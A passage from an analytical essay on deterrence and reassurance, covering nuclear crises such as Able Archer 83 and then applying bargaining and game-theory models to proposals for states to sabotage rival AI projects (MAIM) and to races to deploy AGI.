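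Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, worked out when each situation arises in a bargaining game over territory. If war would be very damaging, a tough move tends to make the other side yield, as in chicken. If war would be less damaging and moving first brings a large advantage, a tough move can make the other side tougher. This suggests that nuclear rivals have little to fear from spirals, provided that a state can always avoid war by conceding. They note that if states instead feared a surprise attack, which leaves no time to concede, a spiral could occur even when war would be very damaging.

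In a dispute between two nuclear powers over an island or a city, a firm stand by one may persuade the other to give way. But if that stand also makes the rival fear a surprise attack on its missiles, it may bring war closer. The government taking the stand therefore has reason to be firm about the dispute while reassuring its rival that it does not plan to strike first.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO staff officers practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The exercise took place every year, but relations with the Soviet Union were unusually bad that autumn. Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, and the United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which would leave Soviet leaders only minutes of warning. In the table's terms,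 Soviet leaders had reason to think the American loss from striking first was falling.

During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded in a secret 1990 report that the United States might inadvertently have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

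Others think the danger was much smaller. In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war and that much of their public alarm was propaganda. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used archives from the former Eastern bloc to argue that the exercise never came close to causing a war.

There is good evidence that Soviet forces raised their alert, but much less that Soviet leaders expected an attack or considered striking first. An alert can be a sensible precaution against a small risk. Even so, Perroots's restraint mattered, because a matching American alert would have given Soviet officers better evidence for what some of them already feared. A government that knows it has no plan to attack can easily overlook the need to reassure the other side. President Reagan later wrote that he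 was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States.

### Ways to reassure, and what they cost

Forces that can survive an attack are the most dependable assurance, because they don't require either side to trust the other. They also reduce the need to act quickly. But they are expensive, and hiding them makes them harder to control. For example, a government may struggle to reach a hidden submarine with an order to stop.

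Stating limits demands less of a government, which can announce which acts would set off its response and promise that nothing else will. It can also attach separate punishments to separate demands. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 partly because the Obama administration had separated nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. With a clear limit, however, a challenger knows how far it can safely go, which invites salami tactics. A later government may also break the promise, as the Trump administration did when it reimposed the sanctions in 2018.

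Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, the hotline, in 1963. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) found that talking can help even though a hostile government can use such a link to lie, provided that determined aggressors are rare enough. In the paper's model, each side sends a tough or a conciliatory message before it acts.

In one model, peaceful governments send conciliatory messages, and so do determined aggressors, who hope to catch the other side off guard. Fairly tough governments, which mainly want to match whatever the other side does, send tough messages. When both messages are tough, the two governments recognise each other's type and hold back. When one is tough and the other conciliatory, both sides are aggressive. When both are conciliatory, peaceful governments take the small risk of trusting the other side. Talk can thus almost eliminate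 aggression that would be certain without it. Diplomats are unlikely to follow this exact pattern, but the model shows how messages that anyone could fake can still carry information.

Provocative acts by others can undo a government's reassurances. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's models, a known extremist in one country makes a provocative gesture, and both countries become more aggressive because each expects the other to react. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped start the second Palestinian uprising. A government that wants to reassure a rival may therefore have to restrain or publicly contradict its own hardliners.

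A government can also give up its ability to attack by surprise, in a way its rival can see. Schelling compared rivals in this position to two business partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

Suppose, with the starting numbers, that one state makes its forces so slow that the rival would always have time to respond. If that state attacked, each side would lose 60. The rival would no longer be worse off for having waited, so it would have no reason to strike first out of fear. The slower state's threshold would also rise, from 1/3 to 3/5, because it would gain much less by striking first.

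However, slow forces may be easier to destroy. If striking them first became more attractive than peace, the rival might attack even if it felt safe. Openness can also invite attack. Baliga and Sjöström describe a small country that doesn't know whether a major power is greedy or fearful. If the country reveals that it has weapons of mass destruction, a fearful power may attack to remove them. If it reveals that it has none, a greedy power may attack because the country is weak. In some cases, leaving the major power unsure prevents both attacks, so inspections could make war more likely. A visible stand-down works best when the rival is mainly afraid and the remaining forces could survive an attack.

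Finally, the target needs a tolerable way to retreat. Schelling warned that an enemy without one may react "like a trapped lion". The threatener can make retreat less humiliating by keeping a concession private, as Kennedy did with the missiles in Turkey, or by giving the target's leader a new reason to change course. Other challengers may learn from a concession that starting a crisis brings rewards, although keeping it secret reduces that risk.

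The side making a threat must also be able to call off its attack if the other side complies. In 1940 the German commander outside Rotterdam threatened to bomb the city and had the raid prepared to make the threat more convincing. The city surrendered, but his order to hold back reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of bombs. A fast or automatic response makes such failures more likely, so a side that relies on one has to work as hard on being able to call off an attack as on being able to launch it.

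### Signs that a threat is provoking the target

An outside observer can start with the target's military preparations. Digging shelters or hiding launchers mainly helps a state survive an attack. If the state also allows less time for checking a warning, or lets junior commanders launch without orders, it is probably becoming more afraid. Many preparations are ambiguous. Submarines sent to sea, for example, are both harder to destroy and closer to their targets. A public backlash like the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's British surveys is weaker evidence, since people can want more weapons and still prefer to give way.

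Jervis's distinction between frightened and greedy states suggests that a threatener can learn more about its target's motives by making a small, reversible concession and watching the response. A frightened target should relax or do something similar in return, while a greedy one is more likely to take the concession and ask for more. One round is weak evidence, because a greedy state can behave well for a while and a frightened one may suspect a trick.

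A target has good reason to stop complying if the threatener adds demands after each concession, as Roosevelt did in 1941, or never lifts a punishment. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* reports that between 2009 and 2019 the American sanctions office added twice as many people, organisations, ships and aircraft to its lists as it removed. Some of those still listed may have done nothing to earn removal, but governments that see few others removed will doubt that compliance would help them.

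The clearest warning that assurance is failing is evidence that the target's leaders think an attack is inevitable. Days before the American invasion of 2003, members of Iraq's elite told visiting nuclear inspectors that the war would happen whatever anyone did. More pressure can't deter people who believe that. Private remarks and intercepted orders are better evidence of this belief than speeches, because a government could feign fear in public to gain sympathy.

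## Judging a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government may also fear that a rival with no plan to attack is building something that would make any later attack easy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would do this. They propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

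### Whom MAIM would deter, and from what

Hendrycks and colleagues direct the threat at great powers, above all the United States and China. They don't expect it to deter terrorists or small rogue states, and propose keeping advanced AI chips away from them instead.

They want to deter bids for a "strategic monopoly", a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all the others, including those with nuclear weapons. They think a state might gain one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

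A rival would have reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, because the state could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and the AI might endanger everyone, including that state, if it didn't.

The threatened response is a ladder of increasingly severe steps:

1. Espionage, to learn what a project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage that slows or spoils the work.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project or on facilities it depends on.
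4. Physical attacks on datacentres or their power supply.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also claim that states already live under MAIM, because today's AI projects are easy to disrupt. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions, but spies and hackers might still get in.

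Even so, they want governments to preserve this vulnerability deliberately, much as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Governments would agree not to fortify their largest AI projects, and would explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also improve their cyber capabilities so that they don't need missiles, and build datacentres far from cities. They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would let them spare datacentres that only run ordinary services. The standoff is supposed to last only until states can verify one another's AI projects well enough to develop the technology more safely.

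### A threat that has to come first

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, whereas MAIM is preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) draw this distinction in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Once a rival has a superintelligence, sabotage may come too late, so the saboteur has to act while the outcome is still uncertain.

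A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is easier to believe than the defender's threat in the running example, because sabotage may still prevent the loss that the threatening government fears. That government can therefore want to carry out its threat when the time comes, so it has less need to tie its hands or seem mad.

A government can wait to retaliate until it has detected nuclear explosions on its soil, while a saboteur has to judge what a rival's research will turn into. With MAIM, we should therefore worry more about attacks on projects that were never dangerous than about bluffing.

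In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work: an unmistakable act to respond to, early detection of that act, certainty about who did it, weapons that survive a first strike, retaliation that is almost certain to succeed, weapons that don't act on their own, and a shared understanding of all this. They think MAIM lacks four of these and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of the seven matter only for retaliation. A saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and a developer who expects sabotage may hold back without knowing who would carry it out.

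That answer deals with two or three of the seven. But for any threat to work, the target must know what would trigger it, and the side making it must be able to tell when that has happened.

### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a government suspects a rival's project and is deciding whether to sabotage it. Let d be the chance that the project is dangerous, s the share of the resulting loss that sabotage would avert, L the loss and C the cost of the sabotage and its aftermath. Sabotage is better than doing nothing if

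d × s × L > C,

or in other words if d exceeds C / (s × L). If sabotage costs 20 and averts half of a loss of 100, the government should act only if it thinks the project more than 40% likely to be dangerous. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to 4%. The graver the feared loss, the weaker the evidence that justifies an attack.

The table shows how the threshold changes if sabotage works badly or might start a war.

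| Situation | Threshold if the feared loss is 100 | Threshold if the feared loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs 20 and averts half the loss | 40% | 4% |
| It averts only a tenth of the loss | Never worthwhile | 20% |
| It averts half, but adds a 5% chance of a war costing 1,000 | Never worthwhile | 14% |
| It averts a tenth and adds the same chance of war | Never worthwhile | 70% |

Much of the dispute about MAIM is about these numbers. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the loss would be so large. They note that Chinese developers have been only about six months behind American ones, that China might steal a leading model, and that nuclear forces might survive whatever a superintelligence could do to them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Nobody has seen a recursion, so a government would have to choose between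 these views without direct evidence for either.

The probability is just as hard to estimate. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations theory, warns against treating uncertainty as measurable risk when there are no past cases to count. A cautious analyst might put the chance that a project is dangerous at 2% and an anxious one at 10%, with no record to show who is right. Neither estimate would lead to an attack if the threshold were 40%, but the higher one would if it were 4%.

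The formula also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Suppose the government puts the danger at 10% and the loss at 1,000. Sabotage now is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 30. If the government waits until it knows what the project is, it will attack only a dangerous one, so nine times in ten it will save the 20. Waiting is then better as long as later sabotage would still avert more than 32% of the loss. So even if the 4% threshold is correct, passing it can be a bad reason to attack today. It matters more how long the government could wait and still stop the project.

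### Drawing a line that developers can see

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, sympathises with MAIM's aim but doubts its design. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the point at which the threatened response begins. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it is.

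Hendrycks has offered, as an example of a red line, a recursion in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this is about the last point at which a government could react. It is also hard to tell when a developer crosses the line. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer can use salami tactics without intending to. If AI systems do half of the work this year and three-quarters the next, neither step looks like a reason for an attack.

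Moving the line earlier brings other difficulties. AI systems tend to improve at many things at once, so a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less than they do. Developers also often find ways to make a model more capable after training.

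Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable line and that deterrence doesn't require precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a line can be too vague, and that a rival threatened with sabotage if it reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would learn very little about where the line is. Governments could make their lines more precise through talks.

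These comparisons only partly fit. If the power grid went down, everybody would know, and only the response would be uncertain. With an AI project, the two governments could disagree about whether anything had happened. Courts decide what was reasonable afterwards, when both sides can present evidence, but no court would hear a case before a government sabotaged a datacentre. Uncertainty about the response can frighten a rival into staying well back, but a rival that is unsure what counts as an offence may simply not know what to avoid.

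MIRI would instead draw the line at things outsiders can count, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of them gathered in one place. A violation would be much easier to see, and a government would have far more time to respond. But the line would forbid much harmless work, so states would give up or postpone some of the benefits of AI. Governments might accept that in a treaty that bound everyone, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting it under threat of attack from the other.

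### Telling whether a rival has crossed the line

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until China had won.

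Chips and datacentres are the easiest to watch, but Arnold thinks they are an unreliable guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model, R1, that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Better algorithms don't show up in satellite photographs. A government would also have to watch many companies at once, at least a dozen of them in the United States, and some of their work might advance too quickly for spies to keep up. Each side would have reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage. An agent who gets inside a laboratory to monitor it can also steal its methods, so the spying could speed up the race.

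The arithmetic of false alarms applies here too. Suppose that one large project in 100 is a bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency recognises 90% of such bids but mistakes 10% of harmless projects for bids. Only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. A government that feared a loss of 100 would hold back, but one that feared a loss of 1,000 would attack. About eleven of every twelve projects it sabotaged would be harmless.

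Arnold also fears that two governments close to success might strike early out of fear of each other, like Schelling's householder and burglar.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think there would be time to investigate, because they say most projections show a recursion taking months or years to produce a superintelligence. The critic David Abecassis thinks it could take only days or weeks. In the example above, whether waiting is better than attacking depends on how long the recursion takes.

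Their first point is right only if governments would sabotage one another anyway, in which case announcing the ladder adds some rules to a conflict that was already coming. If most governments would otherwise have tolerated a rival's project, a doctrine of sabotage makes their mistakes much more harmful. Wildeford and Delaney complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't make clear whether it is predicting MAIM or recommending it, a distinction that matters a great deal here.

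The historical evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. But several states have sabotaged or bombed the nuclear programmes of countries that were too weak to retaliate very strongly. MIRI asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody yet seemed to be threatening or sabotaging AI projects. Governments may not yet have believed in the danger, or they may have been much more afraid of attacking a great power than a country like Iran.

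Inspections would help with almost all of this, but a government must first get its rival to accept them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to provide the leverage. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to depend on a line that nobody can monitor without inspections. A government could avoid the problem by threatening something else the rival values, but MIRI compares that to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will build verification only if they have a strong reason to, and that fear of sabotage could be that reason. This seems plausible if both sides are about equally vulnerable, since each would gain from being able to prove its own project harmless, but less so if one state is well ahead and has more to hide.

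### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

Even if a government has drawn a clear line and can see that a rival has crossed it, MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay the project. Developers can go back to earlier versions of their work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, is usually the model for this kind of attack, but according to MIRI it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly. MIRI's author had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage halted AI development, though this evidence comes from a small number of games.

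Delay may also be too weak a punishment to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. Under the earlier formula, a challenger holds back if the chance of punishment exceeds G / (G + L). Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful project and lose the 10 it had invested if a rival sabotaged the project. The state will go ahead unless sabotage is more than 91% likely to succeed. If the saboteur could inflict a further loss of 90, that threshold would fall to 50%.

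MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the numbers. To deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake, a saboteur would probably also have to threaten wider punishment, at the top of the ladder, and might then not want to carry out its threat. But MIRI allows that leaders who dislike risk might hold back even when calculations favoured the gamble.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state that is determined to race. If rivals tie the threat to the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the state has reason to use safer ones. It would also have to divert money from research to protecting its project. If it fortified its datacentres while refusing to negotiate, its rivals would have better evidence of what it was planning.

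The last of these arguments is the weakest. A company might improve its security because it fears criminals, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself urges states to protect powerful models from theft by terrorists. Security measures that keep out thieves also hinder foreign saboteurs, so outsiders would find it difficult to tell a careful developer from one preparing a bid for dominance.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests relying on punishment instead. States would publicly agree that any state that broke an AI agreement should lose more than it had gained. No state would have to attack on mere suspicion. However, a state that succeeded in building a superintelligence might be too strong for the others to punish. Manheim answers that states would also use the agreement to tell the future AI system what should happen to a state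 that had broken the rules to create it, which assumes that the system would care.

### What a state gains by complying

Covert sabotage makes it hard for a developer that stays behind the line to trust that its rivals will leave it alone. The results of training a large AI system are hard to predict even without interference. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives a saboteur cover and limits the diplomatic damage. But a state that complied and then suffered an unexplained failure might conclude that compliance had gained it nothing.

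Secrecy also makes the message less clear. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an early act of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival notices the sabotage and can connect it to one of its own actions. A government that wanted to send such a message would have to give up some deniability.

A mistaken attack becomes more likely when several states can carry out the threat, because under MAIM a state can expect sabotage if any one of its rivals finds its project unacceptable. Suppose three rivals are watching a harmless project, and each has a 20% chance of misjudging it badly enough to attack. If their judgements are independent, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will attack. The developer would need to satisfy the most nervous of the three. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states with weak AI programmes of their own, such as Russia, might even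 prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models.

### The risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney think the target could deter the saboteur. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. In the example, a 5% chance of a war with a loss of 1,000 raises the threshold for sabotage from 4% to 14%, and a 50% chance would mean sabotage is never worthwhile.

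The United States could refuse to accept MAIM. It could protect its AI projects, hide their progress and commit itself in advance to massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Retaliation wouldn't restore the ruined project, so an American president would face the defender's original problem. China might reasonably doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war over a datacentre. It would have less reason to doubt that Washington would sabotage a Chinese project in return, and that threat might make it hesitate.

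Better cyber defences could also make sabotage more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that advanced AI systems might find and repair weaknesses so quickly that cyberattacks stopped working. A rival would then have only missiles left, and might risk a nuclear exchange by firing them at a datacentre where it wrongly believed the most advanced model was being trained. They also expect better algorithms and hardware to reduce the need for big datacentres, so deterrence could slow AI development but not stop it for good.

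Hendrycks and Khoja generally answer worries about escalation by arguing that having no agreed ladder would be worse, because frightened governments might skip the lower steps. They want to keep projects visible and vulnerable so that nobody has to resort to missiles. Their argument is consistent, but it would require the leading state to leave its most valuable technology open to attack by its main rival. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that Washington and Moscow accepted something similar in 1972. But by then each had thousands of nuclear weapons that the other could not destroy, and neither was giving up the prospect of a decisive lead.

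Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence. An uncontrolled race would also make nuclear war more likely, and they say they can't determine whether deterrence or such a race is more dangerous. They think deterrence deserves most attention if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive lead is close and there are few other ways to prevent it. They prefer cooperation where possible.

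### What the two governments have done

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have publicly adopted MAIM or rejected it by name, but American policy conflicts with it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion article, notes that a November 2025 executive order compared the task in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that such a project would provoke sabotage. President Trump told a reporter in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins."

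Chinese officials have also begun to describe American AI as a security problem. According to *We're all going to die?*, the state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That concern is milder than fear of an American strategic monopoly, and it is not a threat to prevent one.

The two governments have, however, started to set up a way to discuss accidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. On 25 September 2026 the White House said they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and had agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day, but called it a dialogue on AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC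 News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the channel would let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an account of the same speech by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, adds that each country would report incidents involving its own models. Bessent said the governments were still creating the channel.

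Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. The leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

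If an American AI system got out of control and damaged Chinese networks, a quick and truthful message through a working channel might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. A government could send the same message after a deliberate attack, so the channel would work best alongside some way to check what was said. The channel would help much less if a government suspected a secret recursion, because a project that is going well produces no incident to report. To settle that suspicion, each side would have to answer questions about projects in which nothing had gone wrong.

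## Judging signals of readiness to deploy in an AI race

A government trying to judge a rival's progress in AI will also study companies' public announcements. Deployment signalling means showing rivals, through words or actions, how ready one is to release or use an AI system. A company that does this may look threatening even if it makes no threat.

Showing readiness to deploy is a deterrent threat of the kind discussed so far only if it meets two conditions. The developer must intend to deploy if the rival takes a certain action and to hold back otherwise, and deploying must hurt the developer as well as the rival. We can test the first condition by asking whether the developer would still launch if every rival stopped work tomorrow. If it would, it is claiming a lead or advertising a product.

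| What the developer conveys | Would it deploy if the rival held back? | Likely effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| "Our new model is ready for customers" | Yes | It releases its own product sooner |
| "We are far ahead" | Yes | It gives up if the lead looks unbeatable, and otherwise hurries, steals or sabotages |
| "If you release an unsafe system, so will we" | No | It holds back if it believes both the threat and the promise |
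| "We will wait as long as you wait" | No | It holds back if it believes the promise |

A rival may not see these differences. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing program. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A foreign government may therefore interpret an announcement meant for customers as another government's claim to be ahead.

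### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

We might expect developers to hold back a system that could ruin them along with everyone else. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race they may not. His model has two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do everything the human mind can. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. With probability π the system works as intended, and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe D. The leader also spends I on deployment. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

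leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe affects both payoffs equally, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5, the prize is worth 20, the investment is 1 and the loss from a catastrophe is 100. Deploying is worth 10 − 50 − 1 = −41, so a state with no rival would leave the system switched off. But if the rival will deploy regardless, waiting is worth −50, and deploying first is better by 9. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, deploying would be worth −491 and waiting −500, so the difference would still be 9.

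Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, a state in a race deploys for any prize above 2, though deploying is worth more than nothing only if the prize is above 102. Somebody who counted both states' losses would want a prize above 202. Raising the catastrophe to 1,000 moves the 102 to 1,002 and leaves the 2 where it was, so the region grows as the danger does. (One of Tan's formulas subtracts these thresholds in the wrong order, but his conclusion holds.)

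More time for safety research could solve the problem, but a state in a race doesn't expect to have enough. Tan assumes that this research makes success more likely, with diminishing returns. In the example, deploying becomes worthwhile for its own sake once the chance of success passes about 84%. On his learning curve, reaching 84% takes about 2.7 times as long as reaching 50%.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival only 40%, following is worth −60, and deploying first is better by 19 instead of 9. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so a frightening accident could speed up the race. Tan's examples of people who justify going faster on the grounds that they are more careful include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and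 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

### What changes if restraint is returned

In Tan's analysis, fear of disaster restrains nuclear powers but not AI developers. In his nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike survives, so waiting is worth about 0. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 102, and a more destructive war would raise that figure.

The contrast depends heavily on what each side expects of the other. Tan's nuclear state expects that if it holds back, its enemy will too, while his AI developer expects its rival to go ahead. Swapping these expectations would largely reverse the results. A state sure of an imminent nuclear attack may strike first, like Schelling's frightened householder, and a developer whose rival will return its restraint does best to wait.

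Suppose that if one developer waits, its rival holds back in return with probability h, and that both then get 0. Waiting is worth −50 × (1 − h), which is better than −41 if h is above 18%. This step is an illustration added to Tan's model, which doesn't contain it. In general, waiting is better if

h > (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D).

The catastrophe no longer cancels out, because waiting now has some chance of preventing it. If D is 1,000, a 1.8% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify waiting. The threshold for h rises to about 32% if a follower would miss the prize and also lose 20 by falling under a successful leader's power.

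By the same arithmetic, displays of readiness can backfire. A rival with these payoffs will hold back as long as it thinks the other side is less than 82% likely to deploy anyway. If a developer's boasts about its readiness raise that estimate from 70% to 90%, a rival that would have waited will try to deploy first. Threatening retaliation adds little, since the rival already expects to lose 41 by deploying. It needs assurance that holding back will make it safer.

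Reliable information about a rival's readiness can also make a race safer or more dangerous. Tan points out that a leader that can verify that its rival is far from deploying can take its time over safety. But if monitoring shows that one side is nearly ready, the slower side may rush out an unsafe system before it loses the race.

Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs, so he proposes changing them. In the example, waiting becomes better if a leader whose system fails owes a private penalty of more than 18, or if the follower gets more than 45% of the prize. To make developers wait until deployment benefits both states together, the penalty would have to be 200, twice the loss from the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could put up collateral worth twice the damage from global ruin. Sharing the prize could also fail, because a state that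 had come to dominate all the others might refuse to share.

His doubt about pauses is convincing if the rival is certain to go ahead, but less convincing if a pause can change what the rival does.

### A race that both sides could avoid

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one is first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

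Mutual restraint is stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The left side is what a country gains from better odds by accelerating alone, and the right side is the harm it brings on itself. If A is 20, B is 0, x is 0.2 and c is 10, the gain is 6, which is less than the harm of 10. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 10 | −6 |
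| Accelerate | 6 | 0 |

Each country should do what it expects its rival to do, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, although both countries prefer mutual restraint. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. If c were 60, being 10% sure would be enough. If c were only 4, the game would be the prisoner's dilemma of the title. Accelerating would be better whatever the rival did, so both countries would race even though both would be better off if neither did.

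In this model too, the shared cost cancels out once the rival accelerates, because the country then bears it whatever it does. The two papers therefore agree about a rival certain to race. Tan says Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way. But a race to AGI consists of many decisions over months or years, and each side can observe some of the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise accept that racing may be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they find this certainty implausible and think a country's own conduct affects its opponent's. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a bleaker game, in which the countries sabotage each other, and still finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

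Abraham and colleagues also study countries that choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In one version, if either country accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Suppose c is 4, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Before AGI arrives, each country earns 1 per round from ordinary AI if both hold back and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, continued restraint is worth 19 and breaking it is worth 12. If the chance is 90%, restraint is worth 10.1 and breaking it 11.6. Restraint that was easy to maintain can therefore collapse once both countries think AGI is close, and displays of readiness encourage that belief.

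The threat of retaliation also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated, so Abraham and colleagues stress the need for verification. In their model, the countries share the same information and face the same costs. But real governments disagree about how dangerous AGI would be, and a government that thinks c is 4 will race against one that thinks c is 10.

### OpenAI's clause about its competitors

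Developers' real signals are rarely as clear as the choices in these models. It helps to ask what the sender gave up or risked by sending each signal, and what the signal was conditional on.

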